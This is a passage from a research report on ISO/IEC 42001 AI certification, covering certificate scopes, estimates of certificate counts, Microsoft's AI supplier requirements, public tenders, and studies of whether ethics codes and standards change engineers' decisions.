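| ServiceNow | Announced December 2025 | ServiceNow AI, including agents, tools and utilities that use its own or other companies' models | Bright Defense |
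| OpenAI | On its security page in 2026 | Consumer and business AI products and models | Bright Defense |

The AWS entry is the most precise. It lists four services, so a customer who uses a different AWS product for machine learning can't assume that the original certificate covers it. OpenAI's description is much broader, but a customer can't tell from a broad scope which controls the company applied or how it tests a new model.

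The only description of what Microsoft's certificate covers comes from a weaker source, an unsigned web page titled *ISO/IEC 42001*. It reports that Microsoft extended the certificate to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, and plans to add GitHub Copilot and several other products. Gunji confirms that Microsoft holds a certificate and names Mastermind as the certification body for both Microsoft and Google.

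Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 and described it as independent validation of its AI management system. Snowflake followed in June, and Salesforce lists certification documents updated in October. Bright Defense names no certified products for these three. Gunji adds Samsung SDS, LG Electronics, NTT Data, Infosys, Cognizant and KPMG Australia, also without naming products. Many holders therefore build software or advise others, and only a few train the most capable models.

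According to its scope line, Auditdata's certificate covers the company's own use of AI in consulting, in internal work, and to support software development, operation and product improvement. A customer who saw only the words "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" might instead expect it to cover AI features in the company's products.

In August 2026, LGAI Technological Center (2026), a certification body near Barcelona, issued a stranger certificate to the audit company Qualifyze. Its scope is "the Information Security Management System that supports the simplified audit management services", with no mention of AI. Someone may have copied this wording from an information security certificate, and the audit may have been sound. But certification rules require a scope that is neither misleading nor ambiguous, and a customer can't learn from this one which AI system the auditor examined.

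Even a clear certificate refers to the statement of applicability without reproducing it, so a customer has to ask for that document to find out which controls a company left out. A certificate also does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under that law, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

### How many certificates exist

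There is no official total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The ISO Survey counts valid certificates to management system standards each year, but Global STD's summary of the 2024 figures, *ISO Survey 2024*, lists 16 standards and omits ISO/IEC 42001. At least one certificate existed that year, because AWS announced its own in November 2024. The survey has added standards only gradually. It covered seven for 2012 (ISO, 2013) and twelve for 2018 and 2019, according to Harmes-Liedtke (2020) in *QI Data*.

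Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) announced a newer edition, released in autumn 2026, which covers certificates valid on 31 December 2025. Any figure for ISO/IEC 42001 in that edition would be better than the informal tallies for the same date, but it would exclude certificates issued in 2026.

CertSearch, the public database of accredited certificates, could in principle provide a running count. Certification bodies are supposed to upload their certificates to it under a rule that accreditation bodies agreed in 2023, but Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce that rule. DAkkS warns in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that publishing certificate data there may breach confidentiality, and it lists ISO/IEC 42001 among particularly sensitive programmes. German certification bodies are to clear any publication with their customers and the responsible authorities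 first. A search of the database is therefore likely to miss some German certificates.

That leaves two informal figures, about 100 in January 2026 and about 350 in the middle of the year. The lower figure comes from Boston Consulting Group, which announced on 27 January 2026 that it was among the first 100 organisations certified worldwide. Because this describes the company's place in the order of certification, the total could already have been higher by that date if the company had received its certificate some weeks earlier. The page *ISO/IEC 42001* puts the hundredth certificate much earlier, within 18 months of the standard's publication, which would be about June 2025. But that page also dates the first American accreditation of the certification body Schellman to January 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the accredited certificate that AWS, a Schellman client, announced in 2024.

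The higher figure appears in NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), which cites "industry compilations" for its count of "roughly 350" certified organisations. It does not name the compilations or explain how they found the certificates. NovelVista sells courses for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, but it acknowledges that the number is an estimate and that no consolidated register exists. Bright Defense looked for a verified global adoption rate in September 2026 and found none.

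The two figures don't establish that certificates more than tripled in about six months, because one is a company's claim about its own rank and the other is a total of unknown origin. A few hundred is the safest estimate for mid-2026. That fits BSI (2026), which wrote in April that only a small number of organisations had obtained certification.

The real number may be well above 350. The Qualifyze certificate is numbered AI-0029/26. If LGAI Technological Center numbers its AI certificates in order and restarts each year, it had issued 29 in 2026 by early August. That would equal a twelfth of NovelVista's world total, from one certification body among dozens. The numbering might work differently, so this is only a hint, but an informal tally can easily miss companies that never issue a press release.

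### Comparison with information security certificates

The ISO Survey counted 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in 2024, about 276 times the estimated 350 for ISO/IEC 42001. Much of that gap exists because ISO/IEC 27001 is older, dating from 2005.

Japan offers a fairer comparison because its accreditor has published yearly figures since its information security scheme began in 2002, initially under requirements that ISO/IEC 27001 later replaced. According to ISMS-AC (2026), the scheme had 144 certified organisations at the end of its first fiscal year, 423 after the second, 852 after the third and 1,583 after the fourth. By March 2026 it had 8,470. ISO/IEC 42001 was about two and a half years old in mid-2026, and its estimated world total was lower than the Japanese scheme's total at a similar age.

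This comparison still favors information security somewhat, because it counts from the start of a working national scheme for that standard but from publication for ISO/IEC 42001, long before most countries had accredited auditors. ISMS-AC also lists eligibility for tenders among the benefits of information security certification, and demand from buyers can lead organizations to get certified quickly. The early Japanese figures therefore show only that ISO/IEC 42001 has not spread unusually fast, not that it has failed.

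Changes in how the ISO Survey figures are collected also complicate measuring growth. Global STD shows ISO/IEC 27001 certificates rising 104%, from 47,291 in 2023 to 96,709 in 2024. Information security certification is very unlikely to have doubled in one year after two decades.

ISO used to send certification bodies a questionnaire. Harmes-Liedtke explains that some important ones did not reply in certain years, so totals could change just because different bodies responded. The 2024 figures came from CertSearch instead. Johnston reports in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* that the upload rule added more than 1.4 million certificates to that database over 12 months, bringing the total above 2.55 million.

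Chinese certificates seem to account for most of the increase from 2023 to 2024. The table compares the 2024 total, excluding Chinese certificates, with the full 2023 count.

| Standard | 2023 total | 2024 total | China, 2024 | 2024 without China | Change from 2023 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 (quality) | 837,978 | 1,474,118 | 651,851 | 822,267 | −2% |
| ISO 14001 (environment) | 300,410 | 676,232 | 381,019 | 295,213 | −2% |
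| ISO 45001 (safety at work) | 185,166 | 542,527 | 355,480 | 187,047 | +1% |
| ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | 47,291 | 96,709 | 33,359 | 63,350 | +34% |

For the first three standards, the number of certificates outside China in 2024 almost exactly matches the 2023 global total, as one would expect if the 2023 survey had missed nearly all Chinese certificates. Under the same assumption, information security certificates outside China grew by 34%, though part of that increase may also come from better reporting.

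The new method still leaves gaps. The 2024 survey records no more than 6,758 information security certificates for any country except China, but ISMS-AC had counted 7,725 certified organisations in Japan by March 2024 and 8,052 a year later. The survey apparently missed about a thousand or more Japanese certificates, even though the information security standard is far better established than ISO/IEC 42001. If a future edition adds ISO/IEC 42001 and the number of certificates recorded for it then rises sharply from one year to the next, better reporting will be a likely explanation.

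### Evidence that engineers changed their work

No public audit finding or company account identified here describes a test, design or release decision that changed because of ISO/IEC 42001. *CORTEX* cites the two studies that come closest, Mazzinghy and colleagues (2025) on logistics and Ranjbar and colleagues (2024) on clinical settings, for gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted the standard. Greater resilience might reflect better engineering, but reputation and trust could rise without it. The same doubt applies to Digicust's ethics certificate.

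Companies' accounts of certification mostly describe governance. When BSI certified the Australian cybersecurity consultancy Sekuro in April 2026, its assessment praised strong leadership involvement and well-defined governance arrangements, both of which the standard asks for. This praise is evidence of formal adoption, but BSI's announcement does not name an AI system that Sekuro altered.

AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings, meaning that the auditor saw nothing in the sampled evidence that required correction. This is reassuring about the management system, but it doesn't show whether AWS improved its practices before the first audit to meet the standard or had worked this way all along.

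The strongest case that certification has a real effect is modest and concerns AI agents, systems that carry out actions such as sending messages or changing files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a certified organisation must at least record in its risk assessment that such a system takes actions. This would be new work for a company that had never listed its agents, and engineers might limit an agent's permissions once they saw the list. It is unknown whether they do so in practice.

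Certification bodies probably have better evidence in their files. Auditors must describe each nonconformity in their report, and record in a later one whether the company's correction worked. Together, these reports would show how often auditors found missing model tests rather than missing signatures, and what engineers did next. The reports are confidential unless the client agrees to release them. Certification bodies must keep client records for the current three-year cycle and one full cycle after it, so the file on AWS's 2024 audit should be kept until about 2030.

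## Microsoft's supplier rules and public tenders

Companies have more reason to adopt a voluntary standard when a customer won't buy from them without it. The clearest documented example involving ISO/IEC 42001 is Microsoft, which has accepted the certificate from its AI system suppliers since 2024 and for a time required it. Governments could do the same through public tenders, but there is little evidence that they do.

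### Which suppliers need outside assurance

Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance (SSPA) programme covers suppliers worldwide that handle personal data or Microsoft's confidential data, or that use AI systems, in their work for the company. According to Microsoft's *SSPA* page, new suppliers must complete the programme's checks before they start work and repeat them every year. The rules are in the Data Protection Requirements. Version 12, from March 2026, has 63 requirements, and the last 13 form Section K, on AI.

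Each supplier declares which kinds of work it wants to be eligible for. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) gives two options for AI. A "publisher" develops, owns, manages or controls an AI system that it provides to Microsoft, such as a chatbot or a large language model. A "deployer" configures, hosts or runs an AI system for Microsoft's employees, its customers or the public, even if another company built the system.

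Publishers and deployers have the same duties. Every year, a representative of the supplier attests that the supplier meets the requirements, including Section K. The supplier must also provide outside confirmation that it meets Section K, either by hiring an independent assessor or by submitting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A supplier that submits the certificate must still make its own attestation.

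A supplier that chooses an assessment selects and pays the assessor, who must have a relevant background in accounting, ISO auditing, privacy or security. The assessor's letter to Microsoft cannot list any unmet requirements, so the supplier must first fix every problem. This could change practice, because a supplier with no way to turn off a faulty feature would have to add one. But Microsoft receives only the letter, so even Microsoft may not learn what the assessment changed.

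A supplier that completes its tasks has "Green" status. If it misses the 90-day deadline, its status turns "Red", and Microsoft's purchasing software blocks new orders for any work the programme covers. Microsoft may also deactivate the supplier's account in its payment system. Under version 12, a supplier's status can also turn Red if it fails to provide evidence or answer questions after a data incident.

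For a company that depends on Microsoft, this penalty is much heavier than losing a certificate that few customers ask about. But a supplier can avoid Section K by not declaring AI work. It gives up that work, keeps the rest of its business with Microsoft and doesn't have to change how it tests its models.

### What Section K requires

Suppose a company uses speech recognition to transcribe Microsoft's customer support calls. Under the requirements that Microsoft (2026) sets out in Section K, the company must, among other things:

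- agree contract terms for its AI systems and review the intended uses every year
- avoid practices that Microsoft prohibits
- name a person or group responsible for the system
- assess the risks of bias, security weaknesses and unintended consequences, and keep evidence of testing
- state acceptable error ranges for each intended use and provide evidence of the system's accuracy
- document its defences against known attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions)
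- log reported failures and hallucinations (false statements that a model generates) and record how it dealt with them
- plan for incidents, including how long it would take to restore an earlier version or turn a feature off
- have a procedure for a system that proves unfit for an intended use, such as fixing the problem or discontinuing the system

An engineer can test some of these items directly. If a supplier states that at most 5% of words may be wrong when there is background noise, anyone with such recordings and correct transcripts can check. But Microsoft lets the supplier choose the range. A supplier that declared 20% acceptable would still have stated a range, and the assessor's main task is to confirm that the required documents exist.

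The certificate route is less specific. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor works mostly from the company's records and might never look at the transcription tool's error rate. According to its guide, Microsoft accepts the certificate because it considers the standard a close match for Section K.

The guide requires a supplier of online software to show an information security certificate that covers the service it sells to Microsoft, but it sets no such condition for ISO/IEC 42001. Microsoft's reviewers may check the scope of the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate anyway. If they don't, a supplier could submit one like Auditdata's, which does not clearly cover the AI features in its products.

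### How the rule changed

Section K first appeared in version 10, which took effect on 23 September 2024. Schellman, an audit firm that sells both SSPA assessments and ISO/IEC 42001 certification, described the new rules in the Cloud Security Alliance's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (2024). Most AI suppliers could choose either the assessment or the certification, but a supplier whose system had a "sensitive use" had to get the certification. Schellman's *Microsoft's SSPA Program Update* (February 2025) repeats this, and Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) states the same rule for version 11.

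Microsoft (2024) defined a sensitive use as one that could have serious consequences for a person's legal position or life opportunities, risk physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Examples in its 2025 guide include credit scoring, university admissions, medical diagnosis and systems that could generate disinformation to influence elections.

| | Version 10 | Version 11 | Version 12 |
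|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2024 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
| AI suppliers covered | Those using AI in services to Microsoft, except Copilot | Publishers only | Publishers and deployers |
| Items in Section K | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| Certificate for sensitive uses | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional |
| Red teaming | Required | Required | No separate requirement |
| Disclosure of groups the system may serve worse | Required | Required | No separate requirement |

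Version 12 dropped the mandate, so the supplier of a medical diagnosis system can now choose an assessment instead. The guide gives no reason, but one possibility is that suppliers could not get certified quickly enough. *The Certificate You Did Not List* (Singh, 2026) puts the usual time at 6 to 18 months, while Microsoft gives suppliers 90 days to complete their tasks. The mandate can't have produced many certificates, because it lasted only about 18 months and the estimated world total was still only a few hundred a few months after it ended.

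The same revision removed a requirement more closely tied to engineering. Versions 10 and 11 required red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and suppliers had to address the vulnerabilities before deployment. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) lists this among the removed requirements, along with the duty to identify demographic groups that might get worse service. Schellman describes the revision as mostly consolidation, which is fair for some changes, such as merging two items on accountability, but not for removing red teaming. Suppliers must still document their defences against jailbreaks, but Section K no longer explicitly requires them to test those defences by attacking their own systems.

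Red teaming was also where the certificate had been the weakest substitute. In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Schellman compared the original 18 items with ISO/IEC 42001 and found that only red teaming had no counterpart in the standard. Schellman added that a good risk assessment would benefit from red-team results, so some auditors may have asked for them. Still, under versions 10 and 11, the suppliers with the most consequential systems had to use a certificate that didn't require red teaming, so their own attestation had to cover it. Version 12 reduced the requirements for suppliers, which brought Section K closer to the certificate.

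### What public buyers ask for

Public tenders can help a certificate spread. A web search for UK tender notices naming ISO/IEC 42001 returned 20 results, and a similar search for EU notices returned another 20, but none of the 40 previews named the standard.

The search previews are weak evidence that public buyers ignore the standard, because each shows only a few lines of a notice. The searches also did not cover IEEE's ethics standards, or tenders in the United States, Australia or Singapore, so there is no reliable count for those countries.

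Even a complete search of notices would miss some requirements. One EU notice, TED (2026), gives quality 70% of the marks and price 30%, but refers bidders to separate documents for the quality criteria. If a buyer like this awarded points for a certificate, the notice would not show it. A proper count would require reading the documents for each AI tender and separating buyers that exclude uncertified bidders from those that award them fewer points or mention the standard only as an example.

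Some purchasing rules would matter more than any single tender. Crown Commercial Service's *Extension of existing Dynamic Purchasing System for Artificial Intelligence DPS* (2025) concerns a standing arrangement through which UK public bodies can buy AI from approved suppliers. Any condition for joining would affect every company that applied. Procurement Pathway's *PPN 02/24 (PCR 2015)* describes a policy note on transparency about AI in procurement, which applies to all central government departments and their agencies. If a note like that required a particular standard, it could change the requirements in hundreds of tenders.

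Companies that sell compliance services describe stronger demand. ISMS.online's *geographic and sectoral influence of iso 42001 uptake* says that tender scoring and shortlists increasingly favour certified bidders. A-LIGN's *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* predicts that the standard will become a basic expectation within two years. A-LIGN bases this partly on the growing number of AI questions that customers ask sales teams, and concedes that the market may not have fully caught up. These questions are also weaker than a requirement, since a supplier can answer "not certified" and still win the contract.

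IEEE 3119-2025 is a process standard for buying AI, aimed mainly at public bodies, and it covers the purchase from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. A city that followed it might require a benefits chatbot to answer 95% of a set of test questions correctly, write the test into the contract and refuse to pay if the chatbot failed. The supplier's engineers would then have a target set by the buyer, not by their own company's risk assessment. The tender searches and the compliance companies' accounts revealed no public body that has used the standard, but the searches were not specifically for one.

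### The 83% attributed to Gartner

Singh, who runs an AI advisory firm, writes in an essay that 83% of purchasing teams at Fortune 500 companies plan to require "ISO 42001 alignment" from technology vendors by 2027. The essay attributes the figure to a 2026 survey by the research company Gartner but gives no title, link or sample size. Three web searches and one news search found the figure nowhere else.

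Gartner (2026) did survey 101 chief procurement officers in January and February 2026. Its main finding was that 36% felt very confident in their ability to redesign roles and processes around AI. This concerns purchasing departments' own use of AI, not what they demand from suppliers. Gartner also keeps some research for its clients. *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), for instance, refers them to a separate market guide. The 83% figure could come from such a document, so the failed search doesn't disprove it.

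83% of the Fortune 500 would be 415 companies, more than the roughly 350 organisations thought to hold a certificate in mid-2026. Both figures could be right, because companies may not act on their plans and, as Singh acknowledges, alignment does not have to mean certification. A supplier might satisfy such a buyer with a spreadsheet that matches its existing policies to the standard's controls. Even if the survey exists, it would measure how many buyers intend to ask for documents, not whether any supplier had changed a product.

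### What a purchasing rule can change

A purchasing rule affects only companies that want to sell to the buyer, but it can affect them quickly. Microsoft's definition of a publisher includes suppliers of large language models, so, as worded, the rule covers developers of the most capable AI if they provide models to Microsoft under the programme. A developer that already had a certificate, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, could submit it. The rule would then change nothing for that developer, though Microsoft would record it as a supplier with independent assurance.

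The rule applies to Microsoft's suppliers, not to Microsoft's own AI development. Version 11 let suppliers leave AI off their profile if they only used Microsoft's Copilot or another company's AI. Microsoft has had some of its own products certified, and Singh lists GitHub Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Security Copilot among them. These products are therefore audited against the same standard. But the supplier programme doesn't require Microsoft to state error ranges or rollback times for its own systems. Microsoft's internal rules may require something similar.

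Microsoft is better placed than outsiders to find out whether the rule works. The outside assurance requirement began applying to deployers in March 2026, but it already applied to publishers under version 11. Microsoft could ask both groups for test records from before and after that date and check whether testing increased more among deployers.

Comparing suppliers' red teaming before and after the requirement ended would be another test of its effect. If many suppliers stopped red teaming after March 2026, the requirement had probably been making them do it. If they continued, they may have had their own reasons all along, or the requirement may have created a lasting habit. Microsoft's programme guides don't include this comparison or the number of suppliers that have submitted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

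## The ACM code experiment and surveys of engineers

Certificates and purchasing rules apply to organisations, but engineers make many of the decisions that ethics standards aim to change. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a randomised experiment that found no effect of an ethics document on such decisions. The document was the ACM's code, not a process standard such as IEEE 7000. Much of the other evidence comes from surveys and interviews, which show that many engineers do not know the main standards of their field. The recent surveys that name AI standards have mostly been of executives.

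### The experiment

The participants were 63 undergraduates from a third-year software engineering course, who earned extra credit, and 105 American software developers with at least five years' experience, whom a survey company recruited for $4,000. All of them imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of two introductions to the company:

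- The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture.
- The treatment group (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the ACM code was the backbone. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text in another tab.

Each participant then read 11 vignettes, or short descriptions of a dilemma at work, in random order. Most came from questions on a forum for programmers, on matters such as how much user data to collect and how honest to be with a customer. The researchers adapted the rest from a 1998 study of corporate codes by Cleek and Leonard. They favoured vignettes that had divided people in a pilot, because people don't need a code to settle easy cases. Two vignettes resembled well-known scandals. One was about whether to take company data home on a personal drive, much as an engineer at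 the self-driving car company Waymo took code home before leaving for Uber. The other was about whether to write software that evades a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with emissions tests.

For each vignette, participants chose which of two actions they would take or answered "unsure". The researchers compared the two groups' answers to each vignette, separately for students and professionals, and found no statistically significant differences. Web tracking showed that two students had barely looked at the code, but excluding them did not change the result. For privacy reasons, the researchers did not track the professionals' reading.

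| Choice | Students with the code | Students without | Professionals with the code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Take data home on a personal drive | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

The published counts label the answers to the test-evasion vignette only as A and B. A must be the choice to write the software. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story chose to write it, so if B were that choice, at least 19 students would have chosen something other than B, and only 16 did. On that reading, two in five professionals were willing to write the software, and those who had just seen the ACM code were no less willing than the others.

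### How much the null result shows

The university's press release, NC State's *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), has a headline that goes further than the data allow. The experiment could detect only a large effect. If about half of the professionals in the control group would choose a given action, the smallest gap between the groups that a single test would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

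2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/49 + 1/56)) ≈ 0.27

or 27 percentage points. The correction for running many tests raises that figure further. A code that changed the choice of one professional in ten would be a worthwhile document, but an experiment of this size would have detected the change less than one time in five. Detecting it reliably would take about 390 people in each group.

In the vignette on intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first answer, against 50% of those who did not. If the code had no effect, a gap that size would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time in a single test. But the experiment used 11 vignettes, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant gap at the usual 5% level by luck is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. The students' answers to the same vignette hardly differed between the groups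 (45% and 47%), so luck is a reasonable explanation, though a small real effect on professionals is also possible.

People in the control group had just read that their new employer valued strong ethical standards, which may have made them more careful. The experiment therefore measured what the ACM's wording adds to a general appeal to ethics, rather than its effect compared with no mention of ethics.

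Participants saw the code once and had no training in how to use it. By contrast, the Vienna students who tried the philosophical questions behind IEEE 7000 had hours of teaching and a task that made them apply each theory. A process standard also requires a team to produce something, such as a list of affected people, which a code does not. The null result is therefore weak evidence against IEEE 7000, but it does suggest that circulating a document may not be enough to change practice.

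McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions, not conduct. They had first tried interviews, but people were uncomfortable discussing their own ethical decisions face to face. The setting did favour the code in one respect, because participants answered soon after seeing it and without pressure from a deadline or a manager. If the code had no large effect under those conditions, it is unlikely to have one on an engineer who read it months earlier.

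The experiment replicated Cleek and Leonard's with software engineers in place of business students, and neither found a significant effect. However, McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, including one by Peterson (2002) on computer ethics. They also cite one other null result besides Cleek and Leonard's. Akbar, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development*, still cite the software experiment as a sign that industry has not effectively adopted AI ethics guidelines.

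The Volkswagen story may have had more influence than the code. None of the 19 students who recognised it would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it. The researchers suggest that familiar scandals could help developers see the consequences of their choices. But the difference could be a selection effect, since students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

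### What engineers know about ordinary standards

In the ACM experiment, only 39 of the 105 professionals (37%) knew both the ACM and that it had a code of ethics. Awareness of standards outside ethics can also be low, as Franch, Glinz and colleagues found in *A Study about the Knowledge and Use of Requirements Engineering Standards*. In early 2019 they surveyed people who work out what a software system has to do and write it down as requirements. Under IEEE 7000, these specialists would turn a courier's complaint into a system requirement.

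The survey listed ten standards and asked respondents to tick the ones they knew. Of 90 respondents, 41 (46%) did not know ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the core standard of the field, which was then about eight years old. Among the 71 who had worked as requirements engineers or business analysts, the share was about 47%. These figures probably understate ignorance of the standard in the profession, because the researchers recruited through a professional certification body's mailing list and their own contacts, and recognising a title is easier than recalling one.

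Use fell off quickly even among those who knew the standard:

| Respondents who | Number out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Knew ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 | 49 |
| Used it in at least some projects | 34 |
| Used it in every project | 7 |

More respondents (39) used IEEE 830, an older standard that 29148 had replaced, and only two mentioned anywhere in the survey that newer standards had superseded old ones. Franch and colleagues suggest that people may prefer IEEE 830 because it is shorter. Professional certification made almost no difference to whether a respondent knew at least one of these two standards (71% of certified respondents did, and 74% of the others), though experience seemed to help more.

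Across the ten standards, personal choice was the most common reason for use, at about half of the answers. Companies, customers and regulators together accounted for about a third. It is encouraging that many engineers chose to use a standard, but a selection effect is likely because those engineers were probably already careful about requirements.

Engineers may use a standard without knowing its number. In the same survey, respondents reported 50 uses of templates, such as a form for writing a requirement, and half of these were in every project, compared with 15% for standards. The comparison is biased toward templates because respondents listed only the ones they used, but it suggests that templates could be a practical way to introduce ethics standards. A company could add the questions from IEEE 7003 to the form that engineers already fill in before a release. An awareness survey would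 miss this kind of use, while a survey of executives might record it whether or not anyone filled in the form.

### Surveys that name AI standards

Consultancies, certification bodies and international organisations have recently begun to ask companies about AI standards and frameworks. The best-known figure comes from a survey that Stanford's AI institute, HAI, conducted with the consultancy McKinsey for its *AI Index Report 2026*. Two others come from BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025) and Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). The latter relies mainly on what companies publish about themselves.

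| Source | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2025 survey | Business leaders in several regions, excluding China | The standard influences the organisation's decisions on responsible AI | 36% for ISO/IEC 42001, 33% for NIST's framework |
| BSI, August 2025 | More than 850 business leaders in eight countries | The organisation is "taking steps to align" with ISO/IEC 42001 | 26% |
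| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2025 data | 2,972 companies, mostly through public documents | The company says its AI strategy aligns with a formal governance framework of any kind | 13% |

The 36% figure measures influence, which is a very low bar. A company could truthfully name ISO/IEC 42001 if its lawyers had only borrowed a heading from it for the AI policy. Respondents could also name several influences, and 60% named the EU's data protection law, which is not specifically about AI. The survey did not offer ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework as options in 2024, so it cannot yet show a trend for either.

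BSI's wording is closer to adoption, but "taking steps" could mean anything from buying the text to preparing for an audit. In the same poll, only 24% of leaders said their organisation had an AI governance programme, so at least a few organisations were aligning with a management system standard without having such a programme. Only 30% had a process for assessing the risks of AI tools, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires. If the sample is representative, 26% would be a very large number of organisations worldwide, but there were probably only a few hundred certificates as late as mid-2026.

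The poll may also be imprecise. Between February and August 2025, the share of leaders who said that formal processes controlled AI use rose from 15% to 47%, while the share who said that nobody monitored employees' use of AI rose from 10% to 24%. A threefold rise in six months looks more like a difference in who answered or how they understood the question than a change in company practice. BSI sells certification to the standard and repeated the 26% figure when it announced its accreditation. A year after the poll, BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) still relied on the 2025 data and gave no newer figure for alignment.

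Public documents are less encouraging. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO used a language model to extract explicit statements from annual reports, policies and web pages, and analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample. Companies could then correct or add to their entries. About 44% of the companies communicated an AI strategy, but only 13%, or roughly 386, said that it aligned with a formal framework. Of those, 53% cited the EU AI Act, which is a law, not a voluntary standard. Of all the companies, 72% reported no AI impact assessment. These figures measure disclosure, and actual practice could be better because a company may do such work without publishing it.

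The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published the *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* (2025) with a contribution from the AI governance company Credo AI. The report describes how far organisations have set up AI governance programmes. An organisation can set up a programme without basing it on a standard, so we can't tell from the number of programmes how many organisations follow ISO/IEC 42001.

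Stanford HAI also reports that a quarter of leaders credited responsible AI policies with reducing the number of AI incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. Yet only 8% of organisations reported any incident in either year, and among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. If so few organisations had incidents, it is hard to see how a quarter could have reduced them. Some leaders may have been thinking of earlier years or minor errors, but their answers seem to reflect confidence in the policies more than a count of incidents.

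None of these three figures comes from a survey of engineers. A chief executive may know about a policy that never reached the people who train the model. A more useful survey would ask those people when they last ran a test because a standard called for it, and what they did with the result. The share who reported such a test would probably be lower than the 36% of leaders who see an influence, but an outsider could check their answers.

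### Why ethics work stalls inside teams

Interviews give a better idea of what happens between a policy and a product. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) is based on one-hour interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Six worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, three in data analytics, and the others in areas such as product design, marketing and customer support. None was a machine learning engineer. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks. The interviews therefore show how ethics work can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

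Six participants mentioned a lack of time or resources for finding and correcting bias, and six said that their organisations had no systematic tests for it. Where testing happened, it was typically informal and depended on someone's personal interest. A standard that required testing could help, but only if managers also allowed time for it.

Engineers' lack of authority was a harder problem. A senior data analyst said that teams in sectors such as finance and insurance show senior leaders different versions of a model, usually built on different input data, and that the leaders choose mainly by profit, even when analysts have pointed out a bias. Other participants had noticed bias but expected resistance, or had already seen leaders dismiss the issue. Better ethical awareness among engineers would not have changed these decisions. The Volkswagen case was similar. According to McNamara and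 colleagues, software engineers there objected to the test-evading devices, but they complained to management rather than to the authorities.

Ten of the 15 participants also wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Some departments treated compliance documents as a distraction that another team should handle. Three participants described AI councils or steering committees that brought departments together, as ISO/IEC 42001 encourages. The interviews do not establish whether any of these committees had changed a model.

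Ethics work went more smoothly when it also served the business. One participant said that analysts explained models to management using SHAP and LIME, two techniques that estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction, and that management trusted the results more. Engineers therefore had a reason to adopt these tools that did not depend on a code or an auditor. It is less clear that customers benefited, because another participant's company had such explanations but did not share them with users.

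Abstract wording is a separate obstacle. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) reviewed existing guidance and concluded that much of it was too general and too hard to use. To address this, they built an online guide that follows the stages of software development, with a section on self-driving cars. In January 2024 they emailed a survey about the guide to 40 self-driving car companies and received nine responses, two of them incomplete. The respondents found the guide relatable, but several still called its language high-level and asked for precise instructions and examples. They also indicated that ethics comes up more often in the later phases of a project. This fits poorly with IEEE 7000, which starts before design begins, when the plan is easiest to change.

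Nine volunteers cannot represent an industry, and companies ignore surveys for many reasons. Still, some engineers found a guide vague even though it was designed to be concrete. Complaints about ordinary standards are similar. Of the 44 respondents who named obstacles in the requirements survey, 16 criticised the standards, for example as hard to read, too theoretical or too rigid, and 19 cited a lack of knowledge, skills or capacity. Leaders in Stanford HAI's survey also cited gaps in knowledge and training more often than any other obstacle to responsible AI (59%), while only 14% cited a lack of executive support. Judging by the analyst's account, engineers might rank these obstacles differently, because few executives would name themselves as the obstacle.

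Standards play only a modest part in explanations of why ethics work succeeds. Akbar and colleagues reviewed about 150 publications, surveyed practitioners and grouped 20 motivators for ethical AI into eight categories, one of which was "Standards". They then modelled how the categories influence one another and found that staff, coordination, stakeholders and strategy were strong, largely independent drivers, while standards were not. Enforcing rules on data collection and privacy did rank among the most important individual motivators, alongside diverse teams and named oversight leaders, but these rankings reflect opinion rather than measured effects.

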